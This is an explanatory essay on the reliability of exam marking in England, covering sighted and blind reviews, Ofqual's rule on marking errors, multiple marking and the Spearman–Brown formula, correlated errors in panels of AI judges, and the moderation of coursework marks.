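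Closer agreement may mean that the second examiner is deferring to the first, or that she is using extra information. Massey and Foulkes, whose argument Meadows and Billington also report, suggest the second explanation, since the first examiner's notes can point out something she would have missed. They argue that "independence between assessment judgements is not itself virtuous" and that what matters is getting close to a fair mark. Deciding between these explanations requires measuring accuracy as well as agreement.

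### Four ways to review a script

Ofqual's 2015 experiment had such a measure. It used 280 scripts from three exam papers, all of which schools had challenged the previous year, and 32 senior examiners who had handled such challenges. They tried four procedures:

- **Sighted review:** the examiner sees the first mark and changes it only if it can't be justified.
- **Review with tolerance:** the examiner does the same, but the first mark stands unless the new one differs by more than two marks, or three in another version.
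- **Single blind re-mark:** one examiner marks a clean copy, and the new mark replaces the old one.
- **Double blind re-mark:** two examiners mark clean copies separately, then discuss any differences and agree on a mark.

The researchers estimated each script's true score by averaging its single blind marks. The double blind re-mark came closest, with 86 percent of its marks within two marks of the estimate, compared with 74 percent of the original marks. Sighted review was second, roughly five or six percentage points behind. The single blind re-mark, which critics of the system had often asked for, did worse than sighted review.

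The standard was an average that included the single blind marks. This gave the single blind procedure an unfair advantage, but it still did worse than sighted review. The experiment may also exaggerate the advantage of the double blind re-mark, because it started from the same marks. An error shared by all the examiners on a paper would not show up.

A single blind re-mark is weak because it discards the first mark. For right-or-wrong verdicts, an independent re-marker with an error rate of *p* corrects a share 1 − *p* of the wrong verdicts and spoils a share *p* of the right ones. By the review formula, the final error rate is exactly *p*, so students gain only if the second examiner makes fewer errors than the first.

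An examiner who partly "locks" to the first mark keeps some of the information in it. Let *w* be how far she moves from the first mark toward the one she would have given blind, where 0 means that she doesn't move and 1 means that she ignores the first mark. If both examiners have independent errors with a standard deviation of σ, the error in the reviewed mark is:

σ × √((1 − *w*)² + *w*²)

Suppose two examiners' errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 3 marks, and the second examiner sees the first mark before deciding on hers. The standard deviation of the final mark's error is 3 marks if she keeps the first mark or gives the mark she would have given blind. It falls to 2.1 if she moves halfway from the first mark toward her own, and to 2.2 if she moves a third of the way. In Murphy's experiment, the sighted marks differed from the first marks by half as much as the blind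 marks did, and in the Cambridge experiment by about a third as much. If the examiners were moving partway on each script, anchoring on the first mark may have made their marks more accurate.

This model can understate the harm of anchoring, because it assumes ordinary errors that partly cancel. If a good essay first gets a zero, a reviewer who stays near that mark does harm. But the model fits a result by Cresswell, which Meadows and Billington describe, on reviews of students just below a grade boundary. When a reviewer's overall impression overruled the original marks, the results usually became less reliable, while a suitable combination of the two was more reliable than either alone.

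The same anchoring makes sighted review a bad way to measure the first examiner, because it shrinks her apparent errors by a half or two-thirds. It probably affected AQA's team leaders too. In 2004 the Welsh exam board WJEC hid assistant examiners' marks until the senior examiner had finished, and found more disagreement than in earlier years, even on a paper with a fairly objective mark scheme. A board should therefore let reviewers see the first mark when it wants to improve the mark, but not when it is checking how good the examiner is.

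Keeping the original mark when the reviewer's mark fell within a set tolerance made marks less accurate, and a tolerance of three marks did worse than a tolerance of two. On one exam paper, reviewers wanted to change about 80 percent of the marks, but a three-mark tolerance left 87 percent unchanged. Some of the changes it blocked were small but justified.

### England's rule on reviews

Ofqual was considering a tolerance because reviews seemed unfair to students who didn't ask for one. Some teachers described requesting a review just below a grade boundary as a "one way bet." Ofqual's *Making a mark* (2014) explained that most students who moved up from just below a boundary did so because the system favored the second examiner's judgment over the first's. Ofqual said in its slides for a *Summer Series Symposium* that reviewers "will often 'find' an extra mark or two." More than 80 percent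 of the mark changes in 2014 were within the tolerance for the original marking.

Ofqual chose a different remedy. According to OCR's *"New era in fairness" for marking reviews* (2016), since summer 2016 exam boards have had to tell reviewers not to change a mark unless there is a clear marking error, and to monitor whether they comply. If a history essay was given 14 marks and the reviewer would have given it 15, the mark stays at 14. If the first examiner overlooked the last page, the reviewer corrects the mark, even if the page is worth only one mark. Unlike a tolerance, the rule depends on the reason for the change, not its size.

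Requiring a reviewer to identify an error before changing a mark gives up some corrections to prevent a larger number of spoiled marks. As an invented example, suppose the first marker is wrong 10 percent of the time. A reviewer who substitutes her own judgment might correct 70 percent of the wrong marks and spoil 10 percent of the right ones, which would raise the error rate to 12 percent. If she has to identify an error first, she might correct only 40 percent of the wrong marks but spoil only 1 percent of the right ones, and the error rate would fall to 6.9 percent.

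The rule requires reviewers to distinguish errors from differences of opinion. Most of the English disputes that Morin and colleagues studied involved uncertainty about what the mark scheme rewards, so in English the first mark should often stand even when the reviewer disagrees with it.

Ofqual's *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017) reported that reviewers could make this distinction. But Schools Week reported that senior examiners who looked at 173 of the papers agreed with the initial mark on only 28 percent, and on 12 percent could not agree among themselves on a final mark. The sample included some of the hardest cases to judge, so these figures don't describe marking in general, but they do suggest that it isn't always clear whether a mark is an error. Schools Week also reported Ofqual's complaint that exam boards had not done enough to change the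 old practices.

Reviewers may also be more lenient when the mark counts for a real student. On one exam paper in the 2015 experiment, sighted reviewers lowered the mark on 38 percent of scripts, whereas the real reviews had lowered it on 23 percent of the same scripts. Ofqual suggested that reviewers are reluctant to take marks from a student who will suffer for it, but the experimental reviewers were marking on paper months later and may just have become more severe.

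The latest official figures, in *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), cover the summer 2025 exams:

| | GCSE | AS and A level |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews requested | 389,730 | 103,175 |
| Reviewed marks left unchanged | 62.7% | 55.7% |
| Grades challenged | 243,150 | 58,830 |
| Challenged grades that changed | 24.2% | 24.1% |

Only about 230 GCSE grades went down, while 58,500 went up, even though 30 percent of GCSE mark changes were reductions. Much of this is probably because schools tend to choose scripts just below a grade boundary, where one extra mark raises the grade but losing a mark usually changes nothing.

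Altogether, reviews changed 1.1 percent of the 6.5 million grades. Tes warned that this doesn't mean the other 98.9 percent were right, since nobody had challenged 95.4 percent of them. The changes include both corrected errors and any legitimate marks that reviewers replaced despite the rule, and the figures don't show how many there were of each.

### When an AI judge reviews its own verdict

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models*, had AI judges take a second look at their own verdicts. The judges answered questions with two possible verdicts about 534 items, such as whether a chatbot's reply was harmful or factually correct. Six models each used three different prompts. Each model then received the original task and its own full response, with instructions to check the reasoning and the verdict and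 correct any errors.

Accuracy fell in nearly all of the 18 combinations. Biskupski and Kleber measured it by the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma2 9B, had the largest drops. The scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each fell by 0.01 on average.

The review formula makes this result less surprising. GPT-4o's best F1 score before the review was 0.96, which corresponds very roughly to an error rate of 4 percent, since the two kinds of label were about equally common. Even a reviewer that corrected half of those errors would lower accuracy if it overturned more than about 2 percent of the correct verdicts. A model reviewing its own verdicts may well correct fewer than half, because whatever made it misread an answer the first time is likely to do so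 again.

Biskupski and Kleber call second-level judges "largely ineffective," but they tested only models reviewing themselves. Those models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best judges of late 2026. A fall of 0.01 amounts to around five verdicts, and one person supplied all the labels, so the result for any single model could easily be due to chance. Stronger models may be better reviewers, but they also make fewer mistakes to begin with, so a second review has fewer errors to fix and more chances to change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

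### A different reviewer

A reviewer should repair more errors if its weaknesses differ from the first marker's. The best evidence for this in the survey by Silva and colleagues is a panel of several models that scored an AI judge's verdicts and discarded the doubtful ones. The panel did about 8 percent better than a single model in the same role. But it did not correct any verdicts, and somebody still has to judge the cases it discarded.

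In the same survey, Ma and colleagues gave meta-judges several earlier judgments and had them either select the best one or write a new verdict. They examined biases including the bandwagon effect, the tendency to go along with others. Since the meta-judges were about as biased overall as single judges, a developer can't assume that a model will read other verdicts critically.

Developers can measure anchoring directly by having the reviewer judge each answer in an anchor set twice, first without seeing a verdict and then, in a separate call, with the first judge's verdict shown. Suppose the reviewer is right on 80 percent of the answers when working blind. When it sees the first judge's verdicts, it corrects half of the wrong ones (*d* = 0.50) and overturns 5 percent of the right ones (*f* = 0.05). If the first judge is wrong 10 percent of the time, this reviewer lowers the error rate to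 9.5 percent, even though it is less accurate than the first judge when working blind. Replacing the first judge's verdicts with the reviewer's blind ones would double the error rate to 20 percent.

The test should use the first judge's real mistakes, along with the reasons it gave for them. If the developer creates a mistake by flipping a correct verdict, the reasoning will no longer fit the verdict, and the reviewer will find the error too easily.

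### Showing the first judge's reasoning

The case for showing a judge's reasoning is that a reviewer can check it. If a judge marks an essay down for never mentioning unemployment, the reviewer can search the essay for it. When Biskupski and Kleber inspected judges' explanations, they found that those from Qwen2.5 7B sometimes didn't match its verdicts. A reviewer can notice such a mismatch only if it sees both the explanation and the verdict.

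The reviewer may accept a wrong verdict if the argument for it is fluent, especially if both models tend to make the same mistakes. Having the reviewer record its own verdict before it sees any other gives some protection. Ofqual's double blind re-mark, the most accurate of the four procedures, used this order.

In an AI version, a second judge could grade the answer blind, and the process would stop if the two verdicts matched. If they differed, a third judge or a person would see both verdicts and the reasons for each, without knowing which came first, and decide between them by identifying a specific error. The requirement to identify an error is based on the English rule, and a developer should test whether it also helps AI reviewers.

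Suppose two judges each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no answers wrong, and whoever settles their disagreements chooses correctly 70 percent of the time. If the judges' mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong on about 10 answers and disagree on 180. Settling the disagreements leaves 54 errors, for a total of 64. If the judges share half their mistakes, they will both be wrong on 50 answers and disagree on only 100. Settling those leaves 30 errors, for a total of 80. The second pair produces more errors but would look more reliable to a developer who tracked only how often the judges agreed.

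## Why extra markers add less than their number suggests

A board or a developer can have several markers grade the same work without seeing each other's marks and average the results, instead of having someone review the first mark. The markers' errors partly cancel if they are independent. Early studies of exam marking found large gains from averaging, and later ones found small gains. Panels of AI judges often gain less than their size suggests because the models make many of the same mistakes.

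### What a second marker should add

In 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula for how reliability grows as measurements are added. For markers, it is:

reliability of the average of *k* markers = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between two individual markers' marks. The formula gives the expected correlation between the average marks of two groups of *k* markers each. It assumes that the markers are equally good and that their errors are independent.

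In an experiment by J. J. Head, published in 1966, four experienced teachers each marked essays from the same 290 biology scripts at O level, the exam for 16-year-olds that the GCSE later replaced. Brooks (2004), in *Double Marking Revisited*, reports that two teachers' marks had an average correlation of 0.64, which rose to 0.84 when Head averaged the marks in pairs. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.78 for pairs (2 × 0.64 / 1.64) and would require three markers to reach 0.84.

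Luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because both correlations come from the same marks. More likely, some of the pairs had a teacher in common. Four teachers, A to D, can form six pairs. AB and CD have no teacher in common, but AB and AC both include A's errors, which inflates their correlation. If the teachers are equally good, the expected correlation is 0.78 between pairs with no shared teacher and 0.89 between pairs that share one. The average across all 15 possible comparisons between pairs is 0.87.

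Neither Brooks nor Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) specifies which comparisons Head used. The teachers may also have differed in how well they agreed, which would raise the figure. But pairs with no teacher in common could average 0.84 only if some teachers agreed almost perfectly and others poorly. The real gain was therefore probably closer to the predicted rise from 0.64 to 0.78, which is still large.

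### "The same mark every time"

Double marking grew out of a scheme Wiseman described in 1949, in which four people marked each composition in the 11-plus, the exam for entry to English grammar schools. They marked quickly, by general impression, and he added up their marks. He chose markers who were consistent with themselves, but he didn't want them to agree too closely with each other, because he thought different viewpoints gave a fuller picture of the composition. He reported reliabilities of up to 0.946.

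Cox objected in 1967 that using more examiners was "merely a device for getting the same mark every time." Two years later, Pilliner showed that this was true only if each marker was very consistent but agreed poorly with the others.

Suppose four markers mark the same essays twice, and each marker's two sets of marks correlate at 0.9. If different markers' marks don't correlate with each other at all, the team's two totals will also correlate at 0.9, but neither will correlate with a new team's total. Cox's objection is right about this team, because its total reflects only the markers' personal preferences. If different markers' marks correlate at 0.6 instead, the team's total will correlate at 0.86 with a new team's, so it clearly reflects something about the essays.

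A fair test of multiple marking therefore needs a new team of markers. The Australian researcher Lucas later questioned whether Wiseman's figure came from such a test, since it may have measured how well the markers agreed with themselves.

Pilliner called the total a valid expression of the team's consensus, but that consensus can include a shared taste for something like neat handwriting.

### The second marker adds the most

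Lucas tested multiple marking during the live marking of a biology exam in South Australia. Six examiners marked the same 44 essays on a scale from 0 to 6. Only one essay got the same mark from all six, and 12 got a 0 from one examiner and a 3 from another. Lucas found that adding a second marker raised reliability the most, and that adding a third and fourth raised it less.

In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) found the same pattern in GCSE English. Ten examiners used a simplified "levels-only" mark scheme, in which they chose a level for each of two skills but not an exact mark within it. Five examiners marked each of 150 essays.

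| Markers per essay | Reliability | Correlation with the student's mark on another essay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Walland and Benton calculated the reliabilities with a formula equivalent to Spearman–Brown, so those figures cannot test it. The last column is a better test because it shows the correlation with the students' actual marks on a similar essay in a different exam. In classical test theory, this correlation should grow with the square root of the reliability, which predicts 0.69, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74 for two to five markers. The observed correlations are within about 0.01 of these, so the examiners' errors behaved much as if they were independent. However, this test would not detect a bias that examiners share, such as a preference for neat handwriting.

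### Why the gains shrank

In 1976 Wood and Quinn had ten examiners mark 100 O-level English scripts. All 45 possible pairs of examiners were more consistent than the most consistent single examiner. Choosing pairs to balance the examiners' known tendencies was hardly better than choosing them at random.

Later results were less impressive. Fearnley's *An investigation of targeted double marking for GCSE and GCE* (2005) used 100 scripts from GCSE English and AS business studies. The average of two examiners' marks was only slightly closer to a senior examiner's mark than a single examiner's mark was. According to Ofqual's review, random pairing significantly improved agreement for at most a quarter of the examiners and made one examiner's marks worse.

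The largest study, by Black, used 512,224 marks that examiners gave to seeds during live OCR marking in six subjects, including English, geography and psychology. Ofqual reports the interim finding that double marking made marks slightly more reliable on a range of question types but barely improved students' chances of getting the right grade.

Ofqual suggests that changes in the exams since the 1980s may explain the smaller gains. A second marker adds less when single marking is already reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, doubling the number of markers raises a reliability of 0.64 by 0.14, but one of 0.90 by only 0.05. Many whole exams were already near the higher figure decades ago. *A review of literature on item level marker agreement* describes studies by Murphy, published from 1978 to 1982, in which examiners re-marked scripts from 20 O-level and A-level exams blind. Nearly all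 the correlations were above 0.90, except in English, where they ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on individual papers. Head's 0.64 was for essays alone, while a whole paper averages out some of the marking errors on its separate questions.

The studies also measured different things. Head and Lucas compared examiners with each other, while Fearnley compared them with a senior examiner, whose marks also contain error. Suppose the senior examiner and the ordinary examiners all have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 marks. Averaging two ordinary examiners' marks reduces the error by 29 percent, to 2.1 marks. But the typical difference from the senior examiner's mark falls by only 13 percent, from 4.2 to 3.7 marks. Even averaging an unlimited number of examiners would leave a typical difference of 3 marks.

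Black's figures probably understate the benefit for the hardest answers, because seeds tend to be easier to mark than ordinary work. Ofqual did not rule out that double marking would help more in particular subjects.

### Why exam boards chose sampling

In 2014, no board offering GCSEs or A levels in England routinely averaged two examiners' marks. Ofqual's main reason was that marking everything twice would take twice as many examiners, and boards already had trouble finding enough to mark once. The number of scripts had grown from about 2.5 million a year in the 1970s to about 16 million in the summer of 2012 alone. Software can send one script to two examiners at once, which saves time and postage, but the board still has to pay both. New recruits might also mark less accurately. The essay subjects that stood to gain most from double marking were often the ones with the worst shortages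 of examiners.

Checking a sample costs far less than marking everything twice, and Ofqual expected better questions and mark schemes to improve reliability more than a second marker would. When boards do have two examiners mark the same essay, they are usually checking the examiners. According to Tes, if the two marks are within tolerance, the student gets the first one. With a tolerance of four, a student whose examiners give 14 and 17 could get 14 instead of the average, 15.5, so the student gets none of the benefit of averaging.

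Wiseman proposed offsetting the work of extra markers by making each marking quicker, and Walland and Benton's results support this. Their examiners took about 3 minutes per essay with the levels-only scheme, compared with about 9 minutes for the usual detailed marking. For 1,000 essays, three quick markers would need 157 hours in total, compared with 149 for one detailed marker. Using three quick markers raised the correlation with the student's other essay from 0.63 to 0.71. However, the experiment covered only one English question, and its examiners were under much less pressure than in a real exam season.

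### The effective number of markers

The Spearman–Brown formula stops working when markers' errors are related. Suppose each of *k* markers has errors with variance *v*, and the average correlation between two markers' errors is *r*. The sum of their errors contains *k* variances of *v* and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *rv*. Averaging divides the total by *k*², so the variance of the average is:

*v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

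The average of *n* independent markers would have a variance of *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of markers, which is the number of independent markers who would be worth as much as the panel:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The denominator is the same as in Spearman–Brown, but *r* is now the correlation between markers' errors rather than between their marks. A high correlation between marks is usually desirable because it suggests that markers are responding to the same qualities, but when their errors are highly correlated, each extra marker mostly repeats mistakes the panel has already made.

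| Correlation between errors | 3 markers | 5 markers | 9 markers | Unlimited markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

However many markers a panel has, it is worth no more than 1/*r* independent markers, or 2.5 at a correlation of 0.4. The earlier panel of ten examiners who had all learned from one team leader was worth 2.8.

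Even this can be too generous, because *r* doesn't include any severity that all the markers share.

### Nine AI judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 items, the models read two short statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each item, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

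The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. In a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent votes, the majority was right about 94 percent of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

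When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time and wrong on about one item in 11. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong on about one in 5,000.

Using models from different companies didn't prevent shared errors. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.44 between the two OpenAI models. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number to 1.94.

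Comparing the panel with the best judge is slightly unfair, because a developer can't identify the best judge without an answer key. The nine models averaged 67.5 percent accuracy, so the panel did 4.5 percentage points better than a randomly picked judge would on average.

### Are people more independent?

Human panels were equivalent to 5.79 independent markers on these questions by the same formula. This figure comes from a simulation that randomly drew ten of the hundred human labels for each item. The simulation didn't follow the same ten people across items, so the figure is weak evidence about a trained exam team whose members have learned the same standard.

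The answer key also favors the human panels. The right answer was whatever most of the hundred people chose, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct, whereas an answer that most of the models gave could still be marked wrong.

A panel with a higher effective number of markers isn't necessarily more accurate. Careless slips are fairly independent, so a panel of careless people can have a high effective number. Suppose each person's errors have a standard deviation of 6 marks and each model's have one of 3. Averaging the marks of a human panel with an effective number of 5.79 reduces the standard deviation to 2.5 marks, while a model panel with an effective number of only 2.18 reduces it to 2.0.

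### How much does this resemble grading?

Choosing one of three labels for a pair of short statements is very different from marking an essay against a rubric. The sample also included as many ambiguous items as clear ones. On the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, an average of 35 percent of people had chosen the panel's answer, so some of the shared errors were defensible readings.

Ambiguity can't fully explain the low effective number of judges, which was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. The result also held when the models chose the better of two chatbot answers, a task closer to grading. Their errors had a correlation of 0.44, and the effective number was 1.99. The panel's accuracy was 92.7 percent, below the best judge's 95.5 percent. Neither task involved giving a mark on a scale, so the effective number for essay marking could be quite different.

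### A panel that did beat its best judge

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, got a better result from a panel with a similar effective number of judges. They ran seven models with three prompts each, and these 21 judges decided whether each of 12,726 product descriptions supported a claim, such as that a laptop stand is silver. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. Its majority vote was still right 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 92.1 percent for the best single judge.

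The panel's lead over the best judge is probably overstated. The program that produced the descriptions also supplied a label for each claim. Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without further checks whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 89 percent of the products. On those products, the panel was automatically counted as right and any dissenting judge as wrong. An expert who checked 400 of the accepted labels overturned 12. Allowing for such errors would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93 percent and reduce the best judge's accuracy by a smaller amount.

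Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between two configurations of the same model, compared with 0.34 between different models. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8 percent of the time on average, while one model with three prompts was right 89.9 percent of the time. For this task, a developer running three judges is better off using three different models.

### Judges of a different kind

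A judge that works differently from other judges can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. On Jev's 84 most confident errors, three ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0 percent of their verdicts. If the errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been 50.3 percent, based on how often the three models gave that answer to comparable items. For a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent.

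The language models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so shared errors are not limited to the older models in the nine-judge panel. Panels that took the judges' median verdict were never significantly more accurate than their best member. Some of the "errors" may again be matters of opinion. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed.

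### Many marks for one essay

Even independent markers can misjudge a student's ability if they all mark the same essay. Students write better on some topics than on others, so ten marks for one essay don't show how the student would do on another topic. A standard many-facet Rasch model treats the ten marks as ten separate pieces of evidence about the student, which makes its estimate of the student's ability look far more precise than it is.

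The hierarchical rater model, which Patz, Junker and colleagues published in 2002, corrects this by adding a level between the student and the marks. At the first level, the student's ability determines how good each piece of work is likely to be. The model calls the quality of a piece of work its ideal rating, ξ. At the second level, each marker sees the work and gives a mark somewhere near ξ:

probability of mark *m* is proportional to exp(−(*m* − ξ − φ)² / 2ψ²)

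An essay's mark depends on the marker's leniency and inconsistency as well as the essay's quality. Having more markers grade the same essay makes the estimate of its quality more precise, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about how well one essay represents the student.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the quality of a student's essays varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 3 marks, and that each marker's error has the same standard deviation. With *e* essays and *m* markers per essay, the estimate of the student's ability has a standard error of √(9/*e* + 9/(*em*)) marks.

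| Essays | Markers per essay | Actual error (marks) | Error if every mark counted as separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The board learns slightly more about a student from two essays with one marker each than from one essay with ten markers. Similarly, if a developer measures how good a model is by having nine judges score its answers to 100 questions, the result is 900 verdicts on only 100 answers, and new questions may be a better use of the money than more judges.

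The hierarchical model doesn't correct for correlated errors among judges. It assumes that markers' errors are independent once the quality of the work is known, so if every judge overrates long answers, the model will treat the overrating as part of the answer's quality.

### When a panel still helps

Panels work best when their members are about equally good and make different mistakes. Human examiners marking essays often meet both conditions. Three ordinary examiners together did better than a principal examiner in *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers*, the 2019 analysis of OCR's seeds.

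Adding a weaker judge to a panel can make the average less accurate. Suppose the better of two judges has errors with a standard deviation of 3 marks. If the judges' errors are independent, averaging the two helps only if the weaker judge's standard deviation is below 5.2 marks. With an error correlation of 0.4, the limit falls to 4.1. Giving better judges more weight can help in principle, but in the nine-judge study, weighting by accuracy raised the panel's score only from 72.0 to 72.2 percent.

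Even when a panel's majority is no better than its best judge, disagreement among the judges can help people decide which items to check. The nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and those items contained about 90 percent of the majority's errors. In the product study, all 21 judges agreed on 36 percent of the products. An expert checked 100 of the unanimous verdicts that matched the original label and found none that needed changing.

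A developer can estimate how much extra judges would add before paying for a large panel. In the nine-judge study, the estimate of the effective number of judges stabilized after about 200 to 300 items, so an anchor set of that size is probably enough to measure how often two or three candidate judges make the same mistakes.

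## Moderation: correcting a whole batch of marks from a sample

A panel has to mark everything several times, whereas moderation corrects a whole school's marks from a small sample. Developers can similarly correct thousands of AI scores using a few hundred human ones. This works well for a batch's average, but it leaves most errors in individual marks uncorrected and makes some worse.

### How English boards moderate coursework

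Some GCSE and A-level subjects use work such as an extended project or a performance to assess skills that a timed exam can't test. This work is officially called non-examination assessment, but is often known as coursework. Teachers usually mark it themselves, so the exam boards have to bring the marking from many schools to one standard.

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ) publishes the boards' shared rules. Under JCQ's *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments (GCE & GCSE specifications)*, in force since September 2026, teachers who mark the same coursework must first agree on a common standard. As in exams, AI can't be the sole or primary marker, so teachers must review all the work and decide the mark themselves. The school tells students their marks, lets them ask for a review, and then sends the marks to the board.

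The board chooses a sample from across the school's range of marks. Cambridge OCR's *Moderation and regression* (2026) gives the sample sizes: everyone if the school has up to 15 students, 15 students if it has 16 to 100, 20 if it has 101 to 200, and 25 if it has more. At a school with 300 students, the moderator sees at most about 8 percent of the work.

Moderators can see the school's marks and comments. They start with a small part of the sample, and if all of those marks are within tolerance, the board accepts the school's marks for everyone. If not, they look at more work, and the board fits a line that predicts the moderator's mark from the school's. The school's marks still stand if the line would change them by no more than the tolerance. Otherwise, the board normally adjusts all of the school's marks, including those for work the moderator never saw. When the moderator seriously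 disagrees with the school's ranking, the board may ask the school to reconsider its marks or have the moderator mark everyone's work.

Gill (2015), in *The moderation of coursework and controlled assessment*, reports that OCR adjusted 22.5 percent of 35,011 sets of school marks in June 2012. In 28 percent of the sets, at least one mark was outside tolerance. In the adjusted sets, 83 percent of students lost marks and 6 percent gained some. The average change was a loss of 3.9 marks, or about 7 percent of the marks available.

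### What happens to students the school ranked wrongly

Suppose a piece of coursework is worth 40 marks, with a tolerance of 2. If the moderator gives every piece in the sample 4 marks fewer than the school did, the adjustment is constant, and every student loses 4 marks.

Often the gap varies along the scale. In an example from Gill, a school is too generous to its best students and too harsh on its weakest. The line that fits the sample best is:

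adjusted mark = 0.84 × school's mark + 3.62

A student with 36 marks drops to 34, one with 6 rises to 9, and marks around 23 stay the same. Two students in the sample would gain 3 marks, which is more than the tolerance, so the board applies the line to the whole school.

Now add two students from outside the sample, Ella and Finn, whom the school has put in the wrong order.

| | Ella | Finn |
|---|---|---|
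| Mark the moderator would have given | 30 | 28 |
| School's mark | 24 | 34 |
| After the constant adjustment | 20 | 30 |
| After the sloping adjustment | 24 | 32 |

The constant adjustment brings Finn closer to the right mark but leaves Ella 10 marks too low instead of 6. The sloping adjustment doesn't change Ella's mark and takes 2 marks off Finn's. Finn finishes ahead of Ella under both, because a line that slopes upward can narrow the gap between two students but can't reverse their order.

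Moderation can move a student's mark further from the moderator's, even when the student's work is in the sample. AQA's *Moderation of Centre Assessed Work* describes a student who got 49 from the school and 46 from the moderator. Based on the general pattern at that school, marks in this range were raised, so the student's final mark was 52, twice as far from the moderator's mark as the school's was. AQA uses the line for everyone so that students in the sample are treated like the rest.

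Cambridge OCR makes an exception for an extreme outlier, who gets the moderator's mark. If Ella's case counted as extreme and she were in the sample, she would get 30, while an identical student outside the sample would still get 20. AQA's rule treats students more equally, but Cambridge OCR's rule produces more correct marks.

A school can also rank students wrongly because its teachers have different standards. Suppose two teachers have equally good classes of the same size, and one marks accurately while the other is 6 marks too generous. If the board takes 3 marks off everybody, the first class ends up 3 marks too low and the second 3 marks too high.

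Schools are supposed to prevent this by comparing their teachers' marking. Crisp (2018) studied the process in *Insights into teacher moderation of marks on high-stakes non-examined assessments*, using interviews, a survey and four mock sessions. Some teachers said they were slightly harsher on students they didn't know and tended to defend the marks they had given their own students. In two of the three group meetings, the more senior teacher tended to lead the discussion and seemed less likely to change a mark. Most of the teachers interviewed thought the process worked well, and several pointed out that boards had rarely adjusted their marks. Rare adjustments are weak evidence that the process works, because moderators tend to give schools the benefit of the doubt.

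### How moderators use the school's marks

In *An exploratory investigation into how moderators of non-examined assessments make their judgements* (Cuff, 2017), ten experienced moderators from four exam boards explained their thinking as they went back over their work. All of them knew the school's total mark before they evaluated a piece, and many assumed it was right unless they found a reason to change it. One had given a piece 13 marks when the school had given it 8, then looked again and changed the 13 to a mark within tolerance of the school's. Another wanted to cut a student from 35 to 31 but settled on 33, because a lower mark would have put the student below someone the school had ranked lower.

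Seven of the ten moderators read the work in the school's rank order, which probably made them less likely to question that order. A principal moderator said that less experienced colleagues would change a mark by four when they thought it should change by ten.

Ten interviews can't show how common these habits are, but the habits fit the earlier experiments in which seeing the first mark reduced examiners' disagreements by a half or two-thirds. In Gill's data, the school's and moderator's marks had a correlation above 0.95 in 82 percent of the adjusted sets. This may be because schools rank their students well, but moderators who try to preserve the school's order will produce high correlations anyway.

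Anchoring also makes the tolerance wider in practice. Suppose the tolerance is 3 marks and a moderator moves only halfway from the school's mark toward the mark she would have given blind. The school then has to be more than 6 marks too generous before she reports a gap above 3, and even then the adjustment removes only half of the excess.

### Would another moderator have decided differently?

Vidal Rodeiro and Chambers (2022), in *Moderation of non-exam assessments*, note that usually only one moderator sees a school's work. There is little research on how well moderators agree. Tisi, Whitehouse and colleagues (2013), in *A review of literature on marking reliability research*, describe a 1992 study by Taylor of three GCSE components and one at A level, in which between 15 and 40 percent of students would have received a different grade from a different moderator. The study is old, but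 disagreement on that scale would be a serious problem if it persists.

Critics have also objected to the small samples. Tisi and colleagues cite a calculation by Al-Bayatti and Jones of how many scripts from a 30-mark English test a senior examiner must re-mark to detect that an experienced examiner's marking differs from their own. Detecting a three-mark difference took 7 scripts, and a two-mark difference took 13. By that standard, 15 pieces of coursework should be enough to notice a substantial problem, although coursework may be harder to mark than the test was.

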